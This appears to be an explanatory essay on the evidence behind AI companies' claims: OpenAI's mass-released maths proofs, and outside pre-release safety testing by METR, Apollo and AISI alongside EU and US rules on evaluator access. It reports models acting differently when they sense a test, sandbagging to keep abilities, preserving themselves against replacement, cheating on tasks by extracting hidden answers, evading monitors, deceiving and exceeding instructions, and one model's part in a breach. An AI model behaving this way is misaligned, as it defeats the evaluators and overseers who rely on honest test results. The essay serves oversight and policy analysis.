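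Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's (2026) count in *On mass-produced math*.

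One paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie.

That proof is 199 pages long, but it also exists in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to follow the argument and only has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, since a computer can also verify a correct proof of the wrong statement. For the zeta result, the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

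Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results four days after the release. These results are proved regardless of what OpenAI keeps private about the model.

The other papers need human readers to check them, or a formal version later. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics.

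Errors can spread between the papers because some build on others. For example, a 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem addresses whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses two other new results from the same release, so readers have to check those as well.

### Why failed attempts matter to unchecked proofs

The number of failures affects how much to trust a proof that nobody has checked yet, but it has no bearing on one that a computer has checked.

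Suppose a model correctly solves 300 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for every other problem it tries. Suppose too that the company's review catches 99% of the wrong ones. If the model tried 400 problems, about one wrong proof would get through:

(400 − 300) × 0.01 = 1

That is one paper in 301. If it tried 4,000 problems, there would be 37 wrong proofs among 337 papers, or 11%:

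(4,000 − 300) × 0.01 = 37

Judging by the published papers, the model and the reviewers are equally good in both cases, yet a reader should trust an unchecked paper much less in the second. These numbers are only an illustration. The actual model may have reported failure on most of the problems it did not solve, which would leave few wrong proofs to catch. OpenAI acknowledged that some results without a formal version could have issues and promised to fix them quickly. Since the papers are public, outsiders can estimate the error rate by thoroughly checking a random sample of the unformalised ones.

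### Success rate, cost and human help

Taken at face value, the model's success rate was:

372 / 4,000 ≈ 9%

The rate was about 6% if only full solutions count. With so many problems, chance adds only about half a percentage point of uncertainty. The choice of problems matters far more. Leech and colleagues report that the model solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models. That is 18%, twice the overall rate. They also mention a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A company could greatly raise or lower its rate with the same model by choosing different problems.

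A 9% success rate also doesn't show how often the model is wrong when it claims a proof. If it claimed to have solved 400 problems and was right about 372, a mathematician could usually believe it. If it claimed 3,000 and was right about the same 372, about seven claims in eight would be false. Anyone who plans to use the model needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and the published proofs don't show this because they leave out the failures.

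When developers don't report the number of attempts, people guess. In August 2026 OpenAI had published ten results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, then passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. If the rumour was true and the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent about $10,000 for each solution:

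500 × $200 / 10 = $10,000

The October release gave outsiders a number of attempts to work with. OpenAI reported that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription at the time of the announcement's comparison. If failed attempts took just as long, the company used about 32 hours for each result:

3 × 4,000 / 372 ≈ 32

Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours cost $100 to $1,000, which would make the full cost per result about $1,100 to $11,000. Even $11,000 is small compared with a mathematician's annual salary. But someone who wants one particular problem solved would probably pay for a failed attempt.

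The zeta paper contains one of the most impressive and most certain theorems in the release, but it is weak evidence of what the model does with an ordinary prompt. The zeta result and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, were the two results that did not follow OpenAI's standard procedure. A person edited the zeta paper for readability, and Leech and colleagues infer that the result took far more than three hours of computing.

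For most of the other results, outsiders have little with which to check how much people helped. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten. Suppose people had steered the model in a fifth of all the results. Ten results picked at random would include none of those 11% of the time:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A company that picks the ten examples itself can avoid such cases. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but ten examples cannot rule it out.

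Claims about a system can also be wrong when the mathematics is right. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Outsiders could correct Weil because the literature is public, but a false statement about the number of attempts would have been much harder for them to correct.

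### What mathematicians asked OpenAI to disclose

Before the October release, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They instead formed an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. By then, OpenAI had announced that it had many results but had not given details. More than 600 people responded when the group asked how AI companies should release such work.

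AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out the group's recommendations. OpenAI followed some of them only in part.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Both for ten results |
| Time and estimated cost for each result | An average for all results |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems tried in total |
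| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete for 42% after four days, with more to follow |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own page on GitHub, while it looks for an alternative |

The group's first request was that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on private models. Constantin reports that the group fears a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI replied that it needs to evaluate internal models on mathematics and science to develop tools for those fields, and that it was working to release this model responsibly.

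OpenAI has a good case for testing before release, since a company should know what a model can do before giving it to the public. It also has a reason to withhold full records of the model's reasoning, which could help competitors copy it. Neither is a strong reason to withhold the number of attempts, the time each one took or any human help. Publishing these details for all 4,000 problems would reveal little about how the model works.

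Outsiders can also test a private model without receiving it. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians gave AI developers a week to solve First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) confirms that the company ran an internal model on all ten. OpenAI first claimed six solutions and later reduced this to five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The company could not choose the problems or leave out the ones its model failed, but the sample was small. Five out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. A set of 100 would narrow the range to about 40–60% for a model that solved half. If developers also declared their computing budget, number of attempts and human help in advance, as Tao wanted, the result would be good evidence about a model that nobody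 outside the company had used.

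## Outside testing of AI models before release

OpenAI wanted its model to score well in First Proof, but when outsiders test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, the developer hopes for a low score. Testers who run out of time or can't get past the model's refusals may report a score that is too low. Pre-deployment testing is therefore especially prone to false negatives.

METR, a research nonprofit, mainly measures how well models carry out long technical tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also tested models before release (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

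### Five tests compared

| Model, testers and date | What the testers had | What they did not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo and AISI, September 2025 | Pre-release versions, for less than a week | Whether the model behaved well partly because it noticed the tests |
| Claude Mythos 5, METR, June 2026 | Remote access and a little extra information | An upper limit on its abilities |
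| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, June 2026 | The final version, a reduced-safeguard version and the model's raw reasoning | A reliable measure of its abilities |
| Claude Opus 5.5, METR, September 2026 | Remote access for ten business days | Whether it met Anthropic's policy thresholds or was aligned, which METR did not try to settle |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, METR, September 2026 | Remote access to an early version and some company information | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which METR estimated later with more information |

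### Less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo and AISI snapshots (versions saved during training) of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both groups sent summaries "on fairly short notice", and Anthropic printed them in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. AISI got access on 22 September, a week before the release. Charnock and colleagues say both groups had less than a week.

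AISI had less than a week to test Sonnet 4.5, which is very little by its own standards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote before this test, sorts its work into three levels. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as finding better ways to bring out the model's abilities. The deepest level relies on teams of experts and can last several weeks. AISI could therefore hardly have completed the lightest level with full checks, and it would have had no time to investigate unexpected results. It called its work on Sonnet 4.5 preliminary.

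Early results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were encouraging. When AISI told the model in various made-up scenarios that a replacement was coming, it acted to preserve itself about half as often as its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Apollo saw no strategic deception, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models. But both groups found that Sonnet 4.5's output often mentioned being in a test. In Apollo's evaluations, it did so unambiguously 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning raised the possibility of a test. Apollo could not rule out that this effect partly explained the low deception rate.

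A rough calculation suggests how much it could explain. Suppose the model would otherwise have deceived 12% of the time, as often as the worst of the comparison models, and that noticing a test always stopped it. If it noticed only in the 58% of cases where it said so, some deception would remain:

0.12 × (1 − 0.58) ≈ 5%

Apollo saw no dishonest behavior from the model. Either it was more honest than the other models, or it noticed more tests than it mentioned. Testers can't tell which is true from the text alone. Anthropic studied the model's internals to look for signs that it suspected a test without saying so.

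Apollo also found that the model sometimes did worse on purpose when it had clues that a high score would lead its developers to remove the ability. A test of dangerous abilities would then underestimate them, no matter how much time the testers had.

### How limited access produces false negatives

A short testing window leaves abilities undiscovered because testers need time to find the prompts and tools that bring them out. If a hidden ability has a 5% chance of turning up on each working day, testers have a 23% chance of finding it in five days, 40% in ten and 64% in twenty. The chance in the first week is probably lower, since testers spend part of it getting their software to work with the new model. Charnock and colleagues found that access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days.

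Refusals hide ability more directly. A model that can do 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses half the requests will score:

0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 30%

Someone who later finds a way around the refusals gets the full 60%. A reduced-safeguard version lets testers measure that figure before release. Open refusals are easy to count, but a model may also give a half-hearted answer that looks like inability. The model's written reasoning can help testers recognise these cases if it is candid.

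Testers may also receive an early version that differs from the one the company releases. Later training can add an ability or repair a fault, so the test can miss abilities the released model has or report faults it no longer has. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found no significant differences between the early snapshots and the released model in the behaviour that it and the testers had studied. Outsiders could not check this until the model was public. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dated its observations to 23 September and published them on 9 November. Elsewhere it called the snapshot "Model 3 Early". METR thought the snapshot was a substantial improvement over its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. If the released version had improved further, the test would have understated the improvement.

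When a company doesn't disclose what it has already tried, outsiders may repeat the same tests. Imagine that a company's own tests catch 70% of a model's flaws. Outsiders who search in different ways and catch half of the rest would leave 15% undiscovered:

0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

Outsiders who unknowingly repeat the company's tests would leave the full 30%. They might report a clean result in either case, and a reader could not tell which case it was.

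More information can make outsiders depend on the company in another way. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire from Anthropic, and interviewed a member of its staff. METR also had ten business days with the model and could see its reasoning, but it used its own tests only to complement Anthropic's information. This was a sensible use of the time, because METR could not have run 212 benchmarks in ten days, but any errors or omissions in Anthropic's figures would have carried over into METR's conclusions.

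### GPT-5.6 Sol: better access, three different answers

METR had unusually good access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but still could not produce a measurement it trusted. It had access to the final version, a "railfree" version with reduced safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide, answers to a questionnaire, benchmark scores and details of incidents during internal use.

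It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that a task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

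| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The lowest figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. The highest figure gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. The resulting range extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

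METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. This conclusion may well be right, but it was based mainly on the benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities, and METR's own measurement added little support.

Part of the trouble was that METR was running out of hard tasks, and extra days with a model help only if the testers have tasks it can still fail. In November 2025, METR could still place the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes. By June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said it would need to write more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

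### The same question with different access

Testers can compare kinds of access more fairly on models that anyone can download, because they can try several on the same version. Charnock and colleagues cite Che and colleagues (2025), who found that tests using a model's internal state were more effective than black-box questions alone.

Even grey-box access can make rare behaviour much easier to detect. Suppose a model gives a certain short, harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester who asks 10,000 times has only a 63% chance of seeing it. A grey-box tester who can see the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly. This works only if the tester already knows which answer to look for, and a harmful plan can take too many forms to list in advance.

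METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 offers a less controlled comparison. In September, with remote access and some company information, METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but it was uncertain. In early November, it published a broader assessment that included the same snapshot and drew on much more internal information. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Both findings can be true, because a model can almost double the pace of research without being able to do all of it. But METR could hardly have estimated the speedup from the model alone.

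METR's estimate matters because Anthropic watches for a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that internal measures did not show one and that external testing was consistent with this. That testing included METR's, which used five tasks over ten business days. METR (2026) wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Such a short test would probably also have been consistent with a 1.5-fold or 2.5-fold acceleration, so the agreement is weak evidence. The pace may have picked up between September and November, so METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic was wrong in September. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomy.

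METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer read GPT-5's written reasoning and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

A year later, this kind of evidence was becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. When researchers told it to evade their monitors, it could underperform in tests without being detected. This shows what GPT-6 Astra can do when asked, not what it normally does, and OpenAI found the model better behaved overall. Still, testers who find nothing suspicious in its reasoning can conclude less from that than METR could about GPT-5.

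Examining a model's internals can reveal unwritten suspicions that it is being tested, but not how much they affect its behavior. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals suggested that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness. The model might have made the same choice for other reasons, or a worse one.

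### Who controls the published findings

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would only protect confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

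Under Anthropic's terms in September 2026, METR drafted a summary of each test for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. This let METR reject a misleading edit, but readers can't see what changed between the draft and the final version.

If a company can block findings, the published evaluation is weaker evidence even if the company never blocks any, because a reader who sees no alarming conclusion can't be sure whether the testers reached one. Evaluators can reduce this doubt by describing what they left out. After METR published its GPT-5 report, METR employee Sato listed the redactions, which included details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato wrote that none had affected the conclusions.

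METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's choices about what to remove. This kept the redacted material private without requiring readers to rely on Anthropic's word alone, though they still had to trust METR.

Money is a smaller concern. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although it accepts free access and usage from companies, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Developers cooperated in 12 of the 15 reports on that page, and the other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator has some reason to stay on good terms with a company if it needs permission to test the company's next model, but METR openly criticizes its own results, which suggests that this incentive has not made its reports uncritical.

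### Flaws that came to light later

Three cases from 2026 show how hard it is to trace a missed problem to a particular limit on access.

In the most serious case, it emerged after METR's June report that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that another OpenAI model, which the company had not released or named, also played a key role and has since been deactivated by OpenAI. OpenAI responded by isolating its test environments more strictly to stop models from escaping and breaking into other companies' systems.

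METR had not predicted a break-in, but it had reported a possible warning sign. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software, and some of that cheating exploited flaws in the test environment. METR focused mostly on the model's abilities rather than its behaviour because it thought ability mattered more for catastrophic risk at the time. With that focus, more days or deeper access might not have changed its conclusions much.

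In the second case, METR (2026) found minor misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected. Restricted access can't explain why Anthropic missed it, since Anthropic had full access to its own model. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible".

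Six months later, Anthropic changed its overall assessment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company had become less certain because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The change is a reasonable response to new evidence, but it does not show which earlier test should have caught the problem.

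Outsiders cannot identify a short window, refusals or an early version as the cause in any of the three cases. That would require repeating the original test on the same version with only the suspected limit removed. OpenAI made a related point about its own tests six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, when it added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

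### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports her explanation that it showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. It matters more that a model asks before doing something new when a person supervises it less.

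The cancellation is fairly good evidence that OpenAI takes its own tests seriously, because abandoning a launch a few weeks ahead is expensive and embarrassing. It also fits with how the company handled GPT-6 Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing of the model and paused some internal work because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections.

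Outsiders know much less about the standard a model must meet. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The same figure for GPT-6.1 Astra would show how far it fell short of its predecessor, while revealing almost nothing about how OpenAI built it. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the new model was worse or OpenAI's tests had become better at catching deception.

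Outsiders can't tell from a fault that OpenAI caught how many it misses. They also don't know how many other models the company has stopped. They learned of this one from a newspaper, and of the unnamed model in the Hugging Face breach because something had gone wrong. Companies can cancel a model without announcing it, just as they can drop a private variant from Chatbot Arena.

OpenAI could also use GPT-6.1 Astra to measure how well outside testers detect deception. It could give METR, Apollo or AISI several models under neutral names, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and see whether they find the deception in ten business days. DARPA did something similar when it planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge and counted how many the finalists missed. Testing one deceptive model would produce only one yes-or-no result, but developers have other faulty snapshots from training, and results from a few dozen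 would begin to show how often outside tests produce false negatives. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to let a deceptive model run on other people's computers, but testers could work on OpenAI's own isolated machines instead.

### Why companies limit access

Companies worry most about theft and misuse. Hurel and colleagues held workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, with support from Google, and identified seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that stays open after testing ends. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a version with reduced safeguards to help with a cyberattack. These risks are good reasons to keep such a version on the company's own servers and record who uses it, but weaker reasons to withhold a list of earlier tests, which nobody could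 use to steal a model.

Security doesn't explain short evaluation windows very well. An evaluator who can be trusted with a model for five days can probably be trusted for twenty, although a longer period gives thieves more time to steal a password. Staff time and launch dates are more convincing explanations. Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer evaluation can interfere with the release schedule.

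OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to launch its successor in October. Twenty business days of outside testing would take up most of that gap, and a company that waited to hand over the final version would have to hold back a finished product for a month. Handing over an earlier snapshot would save time, but outsiders would not be testing the version people will use. A company could get most of the benefit of each approach by letting outsiders study an early snapshot for several weeks and then repeat their most revealing tests on the final version in a few days.

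Evaluators can also schedule assessments independently of product launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they were using internally. METR tied the work to a fixed month rather than to any product. It stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such an assessment can miss a problem that first appears in the next model, but it covers models that no launch test would reach, including any that a company uses internally and never releases.

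## Rules on what outside evaluators must be given

METR and the other evaluators could test only what each company chose to show them. Governments have begun to set terms for evaluators' access. The European Union has a code describing what outside evaluators should receive, the US government has testing agreements with five companies, and Congress was considering three bills in December 2026. Some of these terms affect how well a test can detect dangers, while others affect only who learns the results.

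### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combine them into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, reduced-safeguard versions, snapshots from training, the written reasoning, and the ability to switch safety filters off | Word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and retraining on the tester's own examples | All internal states, and retraining towards any goal the tester sets |
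| Information | The model's standing instructions, the topics left out of its training data, how its safety filters work, and brief statements about the company's own tests | Detailed methods of the company's tests, and the settings of the finished product | Full reports and transcripts of the company's tests, and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

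Retraining appears at Level 2 because Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box access if the tester supplies only new examples. White-box testers can also change what the training rewards.

Neither the outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 lasted long enough to meet even Level 1. Charnock and colleagues understate what this level allows when they write that its testers lack the time to repeat tests or design new ones. Their table gives those testers 20 business days, which they elsewhere consider long enough for both.

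More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 short questions correctly. A black-box tester who asks each question once gets a score with a standard error of:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

To reduce the error to about one point, the tester would have to ask each question 25 times. A tester who can read the probability of the right answer gets 60% immediately, which saves time in a short evaluation. But black-box tests miss some flaws however long they last. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only after a secret trigger, and testers are unlikely to guess the trigger even if they know what data the company used. Deep access is also of little use without enough time, because testers can't read all of a company's files in three days.

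### What the European Code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which might escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Companies sign it voluntarily, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they have a strong incentive to do so because regulators presume that a company which follows the Code also complies with the EU's AI Act.

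Signatories to the Code must use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own, and give both groups adequate access, information, time and computing power. The Code's examples of access and information include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, the results of past tests and the version with the fewest safeguards. It gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum.

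Most of these duties apply only "as appropriate". The Code defines this as whatever is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match one access level to each of the three:

- They equate Level 1 with best practice, because companies already give outsiders black-box access before release.
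- They equate Level 2 with the state of the art, because companies have sometimes let outsiders retrain models or see word probabilities. They think companies could offer all of Level 2 now.
- They place Level 3 beyond the state of the art. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

This is a useful description of what companies do, but probably too lenient a reading of the Code. Another part of the Code requires every evaluation to use at least state-of-the-art methods of bringing out a model's abilities, and gives retraining as an example. Testers must also be able to match what people who might misuse the model could get from it. If a company sells a service that lets customers retrain its model, a criminal could use that service, and a Level 1 tester could not find out what the retrained model would do. Charnock and colleagues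 themselves warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

The Code also requires a company to finish a new assessment before it releases a deliberate change to a tested model, if the change seriously undermines the case for the model's safety. This rule is looser than the frozen-version rule in Kramnik's match against Deep Fritz because the company decides whether a change is serious enough, but it allows small repairs without a new assessment.

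### Exceptions and reports

A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or as a suitable one that was on the market before the Code. The company must foresee no new kind of danger, know of no important differences between the two models, and find that the new one scores no higher on simple benchmarks. This exception saves evaluators from retesting every minor update, but it makes outside testing depend partly on the company's own quick tests. If a model hides an ability on those benchmarks, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did when a high score seemed likely to have bad consequences, outside evaluators who could find that ability might never get to test the model.

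The other exception is for companies that look early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fail to find one. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. A company could also qualify for this exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, although it would have to justify itself to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

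Under the Code, an evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the company for money, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. The definition does not include freedom to publish them, so OpenAI's right to block publication of some of METR's findings might be compatible with the Code.

The AI Office normally receives the company's full report on the model by the day of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest, by which time the public may have been using the model for three weeks. The public gets at most a summary, without details that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information, and only if publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

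The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let the European Commission fine providers of these models from August 2026, a year after their duties began. That left regulators and companies little time before the end of the year to settle what "appropriate" access means in practice.

### Voluntary agreements in the United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

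*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, sets out the terms of agreements that let the government test models before and after release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which is one of the most valuable forms of access.

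The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Secrecy can make these tests more accurate, because checking whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct may require information that no private evaluator is allowed to have. The secrecy also makes the results hard to publish.

NIST's announcement gives no minimum testing period and does not mention access to the models' internals. It also does not break down the 40 evaluations by company or date, or commit NIST to publishing any findings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long a typical evaluation lasted or how many took place before a release.

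A separate agreement covers auditors that the companies hire themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). In early December, the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company faces no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026).

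A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, but the value of the audit will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see and how the auditor is paid. An auditor that earns a small share of its income from each of many clients can afford to lose one, while an auditor that depends on a single contract for its income would probably fail the EU's test of independence.

### State laws and the bills before Congress

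California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. These laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside evaluators and, with each new model, to report how much those evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by reporting that none were. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act specifies how much access outside evaluators must get or how many days they must have.

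Requiring a company to report how far outsiders took part in a test helps readers interpret the result, though it does not improve the test itself. Without that information, readers might assume that the outsiders tested everything. Disclosing the number of private variants would similarly help readers interpret results on Chatbot Arena.

A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, included a voluntary testing programme and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework proposed so far but thought the override made it harmful on balance. In July two of its backers introduced one part separately as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight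 bill introduced in House*).

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. None of the three had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test | Conditions for release |
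|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The company needs approval first |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |

Evaluators inside a company could test a model at several snapshots instead of only shortly before launch. Under the SAFE AI Act, they would also test models before the company used them internally, including models that are never released to the public. They could work on the company's own machines, without moving the model. Evaluators who spend years among the same engineers may come to share their assumptions, but the government could reduce that risk by rotating evaluators between companies.

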